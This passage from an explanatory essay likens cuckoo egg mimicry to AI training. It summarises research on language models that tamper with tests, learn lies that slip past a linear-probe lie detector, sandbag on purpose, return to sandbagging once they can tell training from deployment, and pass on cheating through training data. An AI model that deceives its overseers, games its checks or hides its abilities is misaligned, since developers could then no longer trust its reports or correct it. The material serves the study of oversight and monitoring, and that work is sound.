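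The examples also influenced which kind of cheating spread. Qwen2.5-7B tampered almost exclusively with the test, as o4-mini had done. Qwen2.5-3B, one of the two models that had discovered cheating without examples, altered the puzzle instead. In biological terms, introducing cheating through examples is more like immigration than mutation. A few birds arrive with a trait that the local population lacks, and selection spreads it.

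In another experiment, Khalifa and colleagues kept the number of examples at 2,000 and varied the share that contained cheating. In all three small models they tested, cheating took hold later with 5% than with 10% or 20%. In Llama-3.2-3B, it still reached about 80% in every case, while in the other two models it levelled off lower with 5%. So making a behaviour rare at the start can delay it and sometimes limit how common it becomes, but a developer can't count on it staying less common.

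### Cundy and Gleave's experiment

The *Countdown-Code* models had no reason to hide their cheating. Cundy and Gleave, whose payoffs the earlier calculations used, gave their models a reason by adding a lie detector.

Several large models wrote DolusChat, a collection of 65,000 conversations. Each gives an AI assistant some facts and a question about them, followed by two possible answers, one truthful and one that contradicts the facts. In one conversation, an app has recommended unsuitable content to underage users, and the company's chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened recently. The truthful answer describes the incident, and the deceptive one denies that there was one.

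The detector is a linear probe, a simple classifier that computes a weighted sum of a model's activations (the internal numbers it produces as it processes text). Cundy and Gleave trained it on 5% of the conversations, with correct labels. By changing the score at which it flags a lie, they could make it catch between about 35% and 99.8% of lies, but catching more lies also meant more false alarms.

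They then used the detector to label most of the remaining pairs. A simulated labeller preferred the lie to the truth about 73% of the time when the detector missed the lie, and about 12% of the time when it caught the lie. Both percentages follow from the payoffs of 2, 1 and −1. Cundy and Gleave used these labels to train a reward model, a network that predicts which responses labellers will prefer. Cundy (2025), in *Peril and Potentials of Training with Lie Detectors*, emphasises that the detector plays no further part in setting the reward. The detector affects the policy only through what the reward model has learned about it.

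Cundy and Gleave trained the policy, usually Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (8 billion weights), in two ways. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is on-policy, meaning the policy learns from its own responses. It follows the sampling loop described earlier, with eight responses to each prompt and the reward model's scores as rewards. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is off-policy. It trains the policy on the fixed pairs in DolusChat, making the preferred answer in each pair more probable relative to the other, and never uses scores for the policy's own responses.

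With GRPO, how often policies lied changed abruptly with the share of lies the detector caught (its true positive rate). When that share was below roughly 70 to 75%, policies gave deceptive responses more than 85% of the time. When it was high, they were mostly honest. For example, a policy trained with a detector that caught 57% of lies lied in 93% of its responses, and one trained with a detector that caught 95% lied in 8%.

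With DPO, deception rose gradually as the detector weakened and stayed under 25% at realistic true positive rates. Even with the weakest detectors it never exceeded 65%, according to *Avoiding AI Deception*, a summary by FAR.AI, the research organisation where Cundy and Gleave work. DPO trains the policy on one lie per prompt, written by another model, and no new lies are added during training. The policy can learn that labellers often prefer lies, but it has little chance to learn which of its own lies would escape detection.

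The strength of the KL regularisation mattered most when the detector was moderately sensitive. At a true positive rate of about 68%, GRPO policies with very weak regularisation told uncaught lies in about 90% of responses. Cundy and Gleave report that stronger regularisation reduced deception towards zero, while *Avoiding AI Deception* gives a figure of about 25%. At a true positive rate of 91%, regularisation strength made much less difference and barely affected DPO policies.

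Before any of this training, the original Llama model already gave deceptive answers to 22% of the test questions, typically where the lie was trivial or where the conversation described outsiders forcing the assistant to lie. So on-policy training only had to find the particular kind of lie that this detector missed.

### Why the switch came far above one third

GRPO policies lied in most of their responses even when the detector's true positive rate was twice the break-even rate of one third. That break-even rate holds only if every lie is equally likely to be caught, but GRPO scored each of a policy's eight responses separately, so the policy could drop the lies that scored badly and keep those that scored well. When Cundy and Gleave tested the deceptive policies at the detector setting used in training, nearly all of the lies passed, even with a detector that had caught 60% of the lies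 in DolusChat.

By that reasoning, a policy with perfect information would keep lying until the detector caught every lie. A scarcity of uncaught lies in the training data seems to have prevented this. The part of DolusChat used for preference training has 58,500 pairs. A detector that catches 70% of lies leaves 17,550 uncaught for the reward model to learn from, while one that catches 99% leaves 585.

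We can estimate how much the reward model has to learn. Say it recognises some feature that is L times as common in uncaught lies as in caught ones. If the detector catches a share t of all lies, then the odds that a lie with this feature escapes are L(1 − t)/t. Lying pays better than honesty when those odds exceed 2 to 1, so the feature has to satisfy

L > 2t / (1 − t)

| Share of lies caught, t | Uncaught lies among 58,500 | L must exceed |
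|---|---|---|
| One third | 39,000 | 1 |
| 60% | 23,400 | 3 |
| 70% | 17,550 | 4.7 |
| 80% | 11,700 | 8 |
| 90% | 5,850 | 18 |
| 99% | 585 | 198 |

In the top row, L = 1 means that the reward model has no information about which lies escape, which gives the original break-even rate. In lower rows, it needs a feature that distinguishes uncaught lies more sharply, and it has fewer examples to learn it from. A fairly rough feature is enough at 70%, but at 99% the reward model would have to pick out uncaught lies almost perfectly, from a hundredth of the data.

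If this is right, a better reward model should make deception harder to prevent, because it can learn the same distinction from fewer examples. Cundy and Gleave tested this with a reward model that they trained directly on the payoffs instead of on noisy preferences. Policies trained with it became honest only when the detector caught more than about 75% of lies, compared with about 60% for the standard reward model. (The 60% comes from their appendix. Their main text puts the standard model's switch at 70 to 75%, so the size of the gap is uncertain.)

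However, they doubt that scarcity explains everything. With the better reward model, deception fell from about 90% to about 25% as the true positive rate rose from 70% to 88%. Over the same range, the share of uncaught lies that the reward model recognised fell only from about 55% to 35%, which seems too small a change to explain the drop in deception.

One possible explanation is that reward training magnifies small differences in score. Take the KL formula with b = 0.1 and a reference model that lies half the time. If the reward model scores honesty at 1, raising its score for a lie from 0.8 to 1.2 increases lying from 12% of responses to 88%. A modest loss of accuracy in the reward model could therefore tip a policy from mostly honest to mostly lying. Cundy and Gleave didn't test this, but it would explain how a policy could switch abruptly without an abrupt change in the reward model.

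### How subtle the lies were

The lies that escaped detection often did so narrowly. In the policy that lied in 93% of responses, most lies scored below the detector's threshold for flagging a response, but many still scored well above honest answers. A lower threshold would have caught them but raised more false alarms. Lowering the threshold makes less sense for a policy that is mostly honest. Cundy and Gleave's DPO policy, trained with an 82% detector, also produced responses with raised scores, but 85% of them were truthful, so a lower threshold would have flagged many honest answers.

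Even so, the GRPO results offer some evidence of novelty. The distribution of scores for the deceptive policy's responses differed from those for both the honest and the deceptive answers in DolusChat, which suggests that sampling introduced kinds of lie that the dataset lacked. The original Llama model may already have told such lies occasionally. Checking this would require sampling a very large number of its responses and searching them for such lies.

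The models' incentive to lie came from the labellers' preference for lies they don't notice, not from the detector. Within the range Cundy and Gleave tested, better detection led to less lying. That range starts at a true positive rate of about 35%, so it doesn't include a run without a detector, which would be needed to measure how much deception the detector added or removed. In the GRPO runs, uncaught lies rose from at most 22% of responses in the original model to a large majority after training.

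False alarms may also reveal information about the detector. In one variant, Cundy and Gleave penalised every flagged response without review, so honest answers that the detector wrongly flagged also earned −1. Deception fell as the true positive rate rose to about 90%, much as before, but then increased again. Cundy and Gleave suggest that the penalised honest answers helped the reward model learn what the detector responds to. These were preliminary runs, and a single policy accounts for much of the increase.

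The set-up limits how far these results generalise. They all come from one dataset, in which anyone who reads the conversation can identify the lie. A formula stands in for the labellers. It depends only on whether an answer is true and whether the detector flagged it, whereas real labellers also care about the quality of an answer. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had already been trained for honesty, and a model without that training might have behaved worse. In the main results, the detector read the original model's activations even when it scored the trained policy's responses, so the policy could escape detection only by changing its words.

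### What the starting model contributes

In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with Llama models of 1 billion to 405 billion weights, and also with Qwen models. They used on-policy training and adjusted the regularisation during each run so that every policy moved about the same distance from its reference model. To address one of the earlier limits, they also retrained the probe on the trained policies' own activations. This changed the measured rate of uncaught lies by no more than the variation between repeated runs.

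With a detector that caught 99% of lies in the training data, uncaught deception fell from 34% of responses in the smallest Llama model to 14% in the largest. Cundy and Gleave had seen no clear trend between 1 billion and 8 billion weights. A rise in uncaught deception with model size would have been easy to explain, because larger reward models learn from fewer examples. When the detector caught 80% of lies or fewer, the larger reward models were better at scoring uncaught lies above honest answers.

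Hollinsworth and colleagues trace the improvement to the reference model. They compared how well the strength of the reward model's preference for uncaught lies and the reference model's initial rate of such lies predicted a policy's final rate of uncaught deception. In 12 of 14 sets of runs, they could not tell which effect was larger. Larger reward models were better at recognising lies that would go uncaught, but larger reference models offset this by lying less to begin with.

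This fits the KL formula, in which the result depends on the starting probability as well as the reward. But it is a statistical association across runs. A more direct test would change the reference model's rate of lying while holding everything else fixed. Training also kept the policies close to their starting point. Hollinsworth and colleagues note that very aggressive reward training may move a model further than they allowed, and a rare lie could then matter more than its initial frequency suggests.

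They also found that a model's on-policy responses can differ enough from a detector's training examples to cause serious errors, even before any penalty has changed the model's behaviour. They trained the detector on other models' answers and tested it on the 8-billion-parameter Llama model's own responses. When set to catch most deceptive responses, it also flagged more than half of the truthful ones. Training the detector on the model's own responses greatly reduced the problem.

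Neither team studied models that reason at length before answering. Their policies used trial and error to find lies that escaped detection, with a reward model scoring the attempts. These experiments therefore can't show how much sooner a model would find such lies by reasoning about the detector, and the comparison with mutation is weakest on this point.

### When the missing behaviour is the good one

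Training can do little to change a model's habits, good or bad, if the model rarely tries anything else. Suppose a model deliberately gives wrong answers and attempts a correct one only once in 10,000 responses. A group of eight responses will then contain a correct answer less than 0.1% of the time. In almost all the remaining groups, the eight responses get the same reward, so none scores above the average and the update from reward is zero.

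Deliberate underperformance of this kind is called sandbagging. A model could use it to hide a dangerous ability in a safety test, or to do poor work that its supervisors aren't skilled enough to recognise as poor. The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models from intentionally* reports on a study by Ryd and colleagues, who tried to remove sandbagging through training. One team trained gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model, to give plausible but wrong answers in up to 90% of cases when its instructions called for them. Another team tried to recover the model's full performance on olympiad mathematics, science questions and programming, with only ten verified answers and supervisors weaker than the model.

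Reinforcement learning alone failed in nearly every case, for two reasons. When a weak supervisor set the reward, the model learned to write wrong answers that convinced the supervisor, so reward rose but accuracy didn't. Basing the reward on the ten verified answers stopped the model from fooling the supervisor, but it never moved far enough from sandbagging to try a correct answer. Ryd and colleagues call this second failure exploration hacking.

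Supervised training supplies the responses, so it doesn't depend on what the model happens to try. Imitating the ten verified answers alone recovered 83 to 99% of full performance. Imitating a weak supervisor's answers recovered 85 to 94%, though only 40% in mathematics when the supervisor was the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B. The most reliable method was supervised training on a weak supervisor's answers followed by reinforcement learning, which recovered 88 to 99% even with Llama-3.1-8B as the supervisor. The supervised step disrupted the model's habit of answering wrongly, so its samples began to include correct answers that reinforcement learning could strengthen.

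The *Countdown-Code* models learned to cheat through the same sequence. Supervised training introduced a few examples of cheating, and reinforcement learning made the behaviour more common. In this case, the supervised examples showed honest effort instead. In both cases, reinforcement learning had failed to find the behaviour without examples, and once they were introduced it amplified whatever the reward favoured. A developer who relies on penalties alone may reduce one kind of deception and still never see the honest alternative, if the model doesn't attempt it.

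Ryd and colleagues trained their models to sandbag, and The Decoder notes that such a habit may be shallower than one a model develops by itself. The tasks were also short. More worryingly, the method depended on the model being unable to tell training from deployment. When the researchers gave it cues to tell them apart, the share of performance recovered with the weakest supervisor fell from 88% to 36% in mathematics and from 99% to 60% in science. In some of these runs, reinforcement learning partly undid the gains from supervised training, because the model learned to answer correctly during training and went back to sandbagging afterwards.

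## What is inherited from one round to the next

Changes accumulate in the arms race between cuckoos and their hosts only because the eggs that survive one round influence the eggs laid in the next. If every cuckoo laid eggs of a random colour, regardless of her mother's, hosts could throw out the odd-looking ones for a million years and still find the same mix of colours in their nests each spring.

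The effects of penalising deception also accumulate only if whatever got past the detector in one round is the starting point for the next. This can happen within a single training run, as each update builds on the last. It can happen between models when developers build a new one from an old one's weights or outputs, or reuse the methods that produced a model that passed the tests.

### Weights carried through a run

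Within a training run, a generation is one update, and each update starts from exactly the weights the previous update produced. Inheritance is more faithful than in birds, whose chicks get a random half of each parent's genes.

Selection in any one update is usually weak. The reference model in the earlier example gave 900 honest answers for every subtle lie. If each update raises the ratio of subtle lies to honest answers by 1%, one update changes almost nothing, but after about 680 updates the two are equally common. If a cuckoo generation takes a year, 680 generations take almost seven centuries. Training can be much faster. The cheating in the *Countdown-Code* models spread within a few hundred steps.

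A training run has only one line of descent, so if an update strengthens the model's tendency to lie, there is no rival lineage to displace it. Developers can create a rival by restarting from a checkpoint, a copy of the weights saved earlier in the run. This erases everything the model has learned since then, including useful skills. It also fails to remove lying that began before the checkpoint. If the model began to lie subtly a third of the way through the run, restarting from the halfway point would keep the lying.

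### Models built from other models

For AI models, a generation is one round of fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on new data. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) describes the resulting models as a tree. The root is a model that has only been pretrained, and every other model has one parent, whose weights it started from.

Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, mapped such trees among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share them. The tree that begins with IBM's Granite 3.1 had 147 models across five generations. The base model had 18 direct descendants, of which 13 were quantisations (compressed copies). Only two of the 18 had descendants of their own. The people who chose which models to build on thereby decided which traits were passed on.

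Models in the same family resembled each other more than models paired at random. But siblings, models derived from the same parent, resembled each other more than they resembled that parent, and random mutation would produce the opposite. If two siblings each change ten traits at random out of thousands, each differs from the parent in ten traits but from the other sibling in about twenty. Siblings can be closer to each other only if they tend to change in the same direction, as when two developers both turn a multilingual model into an English-only one. Two teams that fine-tune one base model against the same detector might likewise arrive at the same evasion, though neither model inherited it from the other.

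Laufer and colleagues measured similarity in the models' descriptions, such as their licences and languages, not in their behaviour. Their trees show that the route exists and that people use it heavily, but not how much of a deceptive habit passes from one model to the next.

The inherited share matters as much as the strength of selection. Animal breeders use a one-trait version of the equation given earlier, in which the gain per generation is the parents' advantage times the fraction of it that offspring inherit. Suppose developers fine-tune eight versions of a model and build on the one that a detector flags least. If flag rates are normally distributed, the chosen version's rate will on average be 1.4 standard deviations below the mean. If half of that advantage carries over, the next eight versions will start with an average rate 0.7 standard deviations lower, and after five generations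 the total reduction will be about 3.6 standard deviations. If the developers train each model from scratch on fresh data, nothing carries over through the weights, so the reduction doesn't accumulate.

A model trained from scratch can still inherit some traits from an older model if it learns from the older model's writing. In the *Countdown-Code* experiment, fewer than 200 cheating solutions by an OpenAI model were enough to seed cheating in models from another developer. A close reader could have found the cheating in those solutions, but some traits seem to pass through text that shows no sign of them.

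The effect is known as subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the standard experiment, in which researchers tell a teacher model that it is obsessed with cats and have it continue sequences of numbers. They then fine-tune a student model on those numbers alone, and the student's answers sometimes start to express a love of cats. According to *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), this happens most consistently when teacher and student derive from the same model, though a trait can also pass between different models if the prompts cover a broad range of subjects. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that students may also acquire traits related to the teacher's.

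If deceptive habits can travel this way, developers can't remove them by deleting every flagged response from the training data. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, an essay on using detectors in training, cites a possible case. (CoT stands for chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.) MacDiarmid and colleagues let a model learn to cheat for reward, filtered the cheating out of its responses and trained a second model on the rest. The second model still cheated. The essay mentions subliminal learning as one possible reason, but the filter may also have missed some cheating. Researchers dispute how general subliminal learning is. The title of *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights.

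### Methods that developers keep

A company could delete an old model's weights and all its outputs and still reuse the reward functions, the mix of training data and the detector that produced it. The company would have good reason to reuse them if the model passed its safety tests. But a model can pass because it is honest or because it deceives in ways the tests miss, so a method that produces undetected deceivers is as likely to be reused as one that produces honest models.

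A generation here is a whole training project, which can take months. Each project provides little information for selecting between methods, only a verdict and perhaps a few dozen scores, while a training run that samples 150,000 responses gets a reward for each of them. Selection can still be strong, because people may permanently abandon a method after one bad result.

### Penalising failures or discarding them

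A test selects for hidden deception more strongly if failed models, or the lessons from them, go into the next attempt. The AI researcher Matt MacDermott illustrated the difference in March 2025 with an example that *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* summarises. Developers have a list of training ideas, 10% of which produce an aligned model, meaning one that does what its developers intend and doesn't deceive them. They also have a test that 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned ones fail. A small change to the weights of a misaligned model that fails can make it pass while leaving it misaligned.

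Suppose the developers penalise failure during training. That small change is the nearest way for a misaligned model to avoid the penalty. Out of 1,000 runs, 100 still produce aligned models and 900 misaligned ones, but nearly all the models now pass. The chance that a given model is aligned may stay at 10%, but the test is no longer informative.

Now suppose they leave the test out of training, run it at the end, and throw away any model that fails. They then start again with another idea from the list. In 1,000 runs, 90 of the 100 aligned models and 90 of the 900 misaligned ones pass, so half of the accepted models are aligned.

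Discarding the models that fail the test only filters them. The 90 misaligned models that pass would have turned out the same without the test. The penalty raises the number of misaligned models that pass from 90 to about 900.

Discarding costs more runs. Only 180 models in 1,000 pass, so the developers need about 5.6 runs for each one they accept. Further tests of the same quality improve the odds quickly, provided that their errors are independent:

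| Tests passed | Aligned models left from 1,000 runs | Misaligned models left | Share aligned | Runs per accepted model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 900 | 10% | 1 |
| One | 90 | 90 | 50% | 5.6 |
| Two | 81 | 9 | 90% | 11 |
| Three | 73 | 1 | 99% | 14 |

Independence means that a misaligned model that passed one test is no more likely than any other misaligned model to pass the next. If half of the misaligned models that passed the first test also passed the second, instead of a tenth, two tests would leave 81 aligned models and 45 misaligned ones, so 64% of the remaining models would be aligned instead of 90%.

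The averages also don't show that a company that can afford five runs has a 37% chance of getting no model that passes even one test. It would then have to release either nothing or a model that failed, and may be tempted to train one of the failed models until it passes.

### When discarding fails

The example depends on fairly generous numbers. If only 1% of ideas produce aligned models, and aligned models are only twice as likely as misaligned ones to pass a test, then a model that passes has about a 2% chance of being aligned. Seven independent tests, each passed by 90% of aligned models and 45% of misaligned ones, would raise that chance to about 56%, but the developers would need almost 120 runs for every model they accepted.

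The training ideas may also succeed or fail together, because they come from people who read the same papers and apply similar methods to similar data. A reader commenting on *When should we train against a scheming monitor?*, a post about a closely related problem, notes that starting again filters cleanly only while the attempts are independent.

Suppose, as an extreme case, that there is a 10% chance that every idea on the list works and a 90% chance that none does. If the first model passes the test, the chance that it is aligned is still only 50%. If the first model fails and the second passes, the two results cancel out and the chance is back to 10%. After two failures and then a pass, it is about 1%. Developers who keep going until something passes will always get a model eventually, and it will be aligned 10% of the time, the same as if they had penalised failures. The repeated failures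 are the useful result, because they are evidence that nothing on the list works.

Developers can also defeat the purpose of discarding failed models by learning from the failures. A sensible team looks at why the last model failed and changes its method, as engineers normally do. The method therefore carries over between rounds even though the failed models' weights don't, and the test ends up selecting among methods. Some changes will make models more honest, and others will only make misaligned models better at passing this particular test. Suppose that, after several rounds, the proportion of misaligned models that pass has risen from 10% to 40%, while the proportion of ideas that produce aligned models hasn't changed. An accepted model then has a 20% chance of being aligned. If 90% of misaligned models pass, that chance falls back to 10%.

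*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* quotes the researcher Beren Millidge, who compares this kind of tweaking to the statistical problem of multiple comparisons. Someone who checks twenty useless drugs, accepting a 5% risk of a false positive each time, should expect one to appear to work. A common remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable risk by the number of attempts. If developers want at most a 10% risk of wrongly passing a misaligned model over five attempts, each attempt needs a test that passes only 2% of misaligned models. Millidge suggests scrutinising models more closely if they have been through more rounds of fine-tuning, keeping some tests entirely out of training, and stopping the whole process if one of those tests finds a problem. The correction accounts for the number of attempts, but it assumes that the risk per attempt stays the same, and developers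 who learn from each failure may be increasing it.

### Whether a penalty can raise the share of honest models

MacDermott's comparison assumes that penalties teach concealment and nothing else. Critics have replied that a penalty might also make a model more likely to be aligned in the first place. Bayes' rule covers both effects:

odds that an accepted model is aligned = odds that training produces an aligned model × (share of aligned models that pass ÷ share of misaligned models that pass)

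Training against a test usually pushes the last factor towards 1, because misaligned models learn to pass. In MacDermott's example the factor falls from 9 to 1. If the penalty also raises the share of aligned models from 10% to 60%, penalising does better than discarding, which reaches 50%. Penalising also takes one run instead of 5.6.

Developers with two tests could train against one and hold the other back. If the penalty raises the share of aligned models to 30% and leaves the second test as good as before, discarding the models that fail the second test gives a 79% chance of alignment and takes about three runs per accepted model. Using both tests only as filters gives a 90% chance and takes 11 runs. To match that 90%, training against the first test would have to raise the share of aligned models to 50%, the same share that filtering with it would have produced. Training against one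 test must also not spoil the other, but it often will if the two look for similar signs.

No one has measured how much a penalty raises the share of aligned models among systems like those companies release, so the dispute is mostly about what to expect. Timing may matter. Early in training, a model may be too weak to fool the test, and behaving honestly may be the easiest way to pass. If habits formed then persist, an early penalty could do good that a late one couldn't. By the end of training, a capable model has more ways to pass the test without otherwise changing.

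*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* tentatively favours training against some detectors and reserving others for evaluation. One of its arguments is that developers already do something similar when they reward answers that look good to a human or an AI judge, which is an imperfect indicator of what they want. The essay considers current models fairly well aligned as a result. It quotes the researcher Neel Nanda, who sees no fundamental reason why training on a model's behaviour should be acceptable and training on its internal workings forbidden. On this view, developers can't avoid training on imperfect indicators, so they have to decide which ones to use.

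The essay is much less favourable to plain penalties, which it predicts will teach misbehaviour that is hard to detect. It favours using the detector to find problems and then treating them in some other way. Developers might repair the flaw in a task that let the model cheat, or have a second model describe the misbehaviour in general terms, derive a principle from the description, and train the original model to reason from that principle. A coding assistant that had rewritten its tests would learn to report failures plainly, a principle that also covers ways of hiding failure the detector has never encountered. This is meant to teach the lesson without rewarding the model for evading the detector. The essay supports this approach more with argument than with measurements.

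Another option on its list is to drop flagged responses from training instead of penalising them. This differs from MacDermott's discarding, which removes a whole model and so ends a line of descent. A dropped response causes no update, but the same weights are still trained on the lies that the detector missed.

Much of the disagreement in the comments concerns the burden of proof. Bronson Schoen argues that it is essential to keep a detector out of training, and that companies tend to assume a technique is harmless until someone shows otherwise. The essay's author agrees that such detectors are valuable but questions whether they are essential, since parents don't usually avoid teaching a child good behaviour to keep a way of testing the child. The analogy isn't very reassuring, because parents also see over many years, without having to test for it, how a child behaves when nobody is teaching.

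The essay supports training away careless work and cheating on tasks more readily than scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals that its developers didn't intend. It says developers should probably not deploy a model at all if they catch it scheming.

### How well a penalty has to generalise

*When should we train against a scheming monitor?* turns the choice into a formula. It divides the models that training might produce into aligned models, weak schemers (which the monitor catches at least some of the time) and strong schemers (which it misses). Their shares, a, w and s, add up to 1. Training against the monitor eliminates the weak schemers, and the other two kinds take over their share.

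If training favours neither aligned models nor strong schemers over the other, both shares grow in proportion. In the post's example, 60% of models are weak schemers. If another 30% are aligned and 10% are strong schemers, training that removes the weak schemers leaves 75% aligned and 25% strong schemers. This more than doubles the chances of both a good outcome and the worst one.

Training might also teach something more general than how to avoid the monitor, so that aligned models gain more than strong schemers do. Let k be the factor by which training multiplies the ratio of aligned models to strong schemers. (The post's symbol is R, which stands for reward in the formulas above.) The ratio was a/s and becomes ka/s, so the new share of strong schemers is

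s / (s + ka)

This is no larger than the old share s if s + ka is at least 1. Since 1 = a + w + s, the condition is

k ≥ 1 + w/a

In the example, k has to be at least 1 + 0.6/0.3 = 3, so training must triple the ratio of aligned models to strong schemers just to keep strong schemers from becoming more common. The post finds little evidence that training against a monitor of a model's reasoning would generalise that well, and concludes that developers in this position shouldn't train this way.

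The formula implies that developers should be more cautious about training the more often the monitor finds something. If 10% of models are weak schemers and 80% are aligned, k has to be only about 1.1. If 85% are weak schemers and 5% are aligned, it has to be 18. The variable w is the share of models that scheme detectably, not the number of detected cases, so a higher w doesn't by itself give training more examples of what to avoid. When most models are weak schemers, training has to move most of the probability elsewhere, and if even a small fraction of it goes to strong schemers, their share grows a lot. A thousand alarms from a single model are a different case, and the post accepts that training on those might work out well.

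The formula applies to responses as well as to models, because its derivation uses only shares. In the earlier three-behaviour example, subtle lies became rarer only if k exceeded 1 + 9.9/90, or 1.11. At b = 1, k was exp(1 − 2), or 0.37, when an uncaught lie earned 2, and exp(1 − 0.5), or 1.65, when it earned 0.5. The formula doesn't match the example exactly, because some crude lies survived, but the comparison suggests that k depends largely on whether uncaught deception earns more than honesty.

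MacDermott's numbers look quite different under this formula. Before any test, 10% of his models are aligned, 81% are misaligned and would fail, and 9% are misaligned and would pass. Discarding the failures raises the aligned share from 10% to about 50%, but it also raises the share that are misaligned and undetectable by the test from 9% to about 50%. MacDermott counts the first change, and *When should we train against a scheming monitor?* counts the second. The choice between them depends on how much harm a weak, detectable schemer would do. If developers can monitor it in use and stop it in time, a strong, undetectable schemer is far worse, and the caution built into the formula makes sense. If they are about to hand over enough authority for a weak schemer to be catastrophic too, the post acknowledges that getting rid of weak schemers may be worth the risk.

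One commenter on the post objects, more basically, that developers can't currently estimate k. The post suggests training against some monitors and checking the result with others, but the commenter doubts that enough sufficiently different monitors exist. Training against a monitor also makes it useless for measurement, and companies have an incentive to announce success once the alarms stop. A reply in the same discussion defends training against failures that are frequent and individually minor, such as sandbagging, because developers gain little from seeing the same failure repeatedly. The post concedes that the formula replaces one hard judgement with another. The second judgement is narrower, though, and an experiment could provide some evidence about it.

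### A simulated population

All these examples cover a single round of testing. Eicher (2026), in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, simulated many rounds. Each simulated model is a collection of "beliefs", and each belief has an alignment signal, which measures how much it helps on a test, and a true value, which measures how much good it does in the world. A belief is deceptive if its signal is positive and its value is negative. In every generation, the models answer test questions that activate some of their beliefs, and a model's score is the average signal of those beliefs. Models with higher scores are more likely to become parents. Their offspring inherit all their beliefs, and in some versions a mutation then swaps a few for others from a common pool.

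In the simplest version, signal and value follow a bell-shaped distribution with correlation ρ. The expected share of deceptive beliefs at the start is

1/4 − arcsin(ρ) / 2π

Before selection, the deceptive share is 25% when the test has no relation to true value, about 10% at a correlation of 0.8 and zero when the correlation is perfect. Selection raised the share to about 35% on average when there was no correlation, and it stayed at zero when the correlation was perfect. The strength of selection, meaning how much a better score improved a model's chance of reproducing, mostly changed how fast the population settled and had little effect on where it settled.

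Eicher then drew beliefs from three clusters. Benign beliefs had high signals and high value, neutral ones had low signals and slightly positive value, and deceptive ones had the same high signals as the benign ones but negative value. When deceptive beliefs started at 10% of the total, they ended at about 32%, and when they started at 50%, they ended at about 55%.

The test can't distinguish the deceptive cluster from the benign one, and both outscore the neutral one, so both spread while the neutral one shrinks. But some of the reported rise from 10% to 32% may come from a change of measure. The 10% is the share of beliefs that come from the deceptive cluster, while the 32% is the share of all beliefs with a positive signal and a negative value, which can include stray beliefs from the other clusters. If the remaining 90% had been split evenly between benign and neutral, removing every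 neutral belief would have raised the deceptive cluster's share only to 18%.

Without mutation, the simulated models could only reshuffle what the first generation contained, and scores soon levelled off. Mutation raised the average final score from 0.70 to 0.96 under strong selection. But with mutation, true value fell slightly as selection became stronger, from −0.058 to −0.083. The better scores came from beliefs that suited the test, which was only partly related to true value.

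In the last set of simulations, the test could change as well. Eicher compared several changes with a baseline in which the test stayed fixed and nothing mutated:

| Change from the baseline | Test score | True value | Deceptive share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updated questions alone | No clear change | −0.060 | Not reported in the main text |
| Better evaluators alone | −0.101 | +0.048, borderline | −0.044 |
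| Updated questions, better evaluators and mutation | No clear change | +0.122 | −0.087 |

Updating the questions meant replacing redundant ones with others aimed at beliefs that were common in successful models, associated with bad outcomes or poorly covered by the existing test. On its own, this made the population worse. Eicher suggests that it may temporarily disrupt the population before the models adapt. Improving the evaluators meant increasing the correlation between signal and value over time. This reduced deception but also lowered test scores, which Eicher regards as economically damaging. Only combining the two lowered the deceptive share and raised true value while keeping scores steady, and the deceptive share fell by less than nine percentage points.

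Eicher concludes that no single measure is enough and that the three reinforce one another. The simulations support the first claim better than the second. Eicher didn't test the measures in pairs, so better evaluators and mutation might have done nearly as well without updated questions.

The simulation contains no language models. Its beliefs are separate items with fixed values, and no simulated model can reason about the test or learn during its lifetime. The simulation also assumes inheritance rather than demonstrating it. Eicher likens inheritance to fine-tuning from an earlier checkpoint, reusing data and copying a model's design, but the simulated offspring copy their parents' beliefs perfectly apart from mutations, and real models may not inherit so exactly. If each generation drew its beliefs from the original pool, the deceptive share would return to its starting value every time,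 however strict the test used to select the parents.

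## Detectors that evolve and detectors that people design

In most of the examples so far, the detector stayed the same while the deceiver changed. Cuckoo hosts, however, have become better at recognising foreign eggs over many generations, without being told which eggs were foreign. Developers improve their detectors too, but they need some way to find out which responses were deceptive.

### How evolution scores a host's mistakes

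A reed warbler that accepts a cuckoo's egg never discovers its mistake. *Cuckoos and cowbirds versus hosts* (Davies, 1999) describes how the parents feed the cuckoo chick for about five weeks, although it grows to six times their weight. Even hosts that throw out odd eggs never reject the common cuckoo's chick.

The warblers learn nothing from this, but they raise no young of their own from that nest. A pair that threw out the egg may raise most of a brood. Natural selection therefore acts on whether a host's response matched what was really in the egg. It also acts against the opposite mistake, since a host that throws out its own egg raises fewer young.

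Species that have not needed this ability mostly lack it. Some small birds are unsuitable hosts for cuckoos because they nest in holes or feed their chicks seeds, and Davies reports that these species seldom reject odd eggs.

Hosts also use cues other than the egg's appearance. In experiments with model eggs, reed warblers were more likely to reject a good imitation if it appeared at dawn, when they lay their own eggs, or if they had seen a stuffed cuckoo on the nest. They rejected every imitation that appeared before they had started to lay. Real cuckoos lay in the afternoon, after the host has begun its clutch, and spend less than ten seconds at the nest. The cuckoo's adaptation to its host's detector therefore includes the timing and speed of its laying as well as mimicry.

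### Where to set the threshold

A host could avoid raising cuckoos by throwing out every egg that looks at all unusual, but it would lose some of its own eggs, which vary too. The biologist Kern Reeve proposed a set of models for this kind of problem in 1989. *The evolution of conspecific acceptance threshold models* (Scharf, Suarez and colleagues, 2020), which Reeve co-wrote, reviews them. In these models, an animal accepts anything that differs from what it is looking for by less than some threshold, and rejects the rest. A stricter threshold makes it accept fewer things it should reject, but also reject more things it should accept. The best threshold depends on how often the animal meets each kind and how much harm each mistake does.

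Suppose an egg differs from the host's usual egg by an amount d. In a simple version of the rule, the host should reject it if

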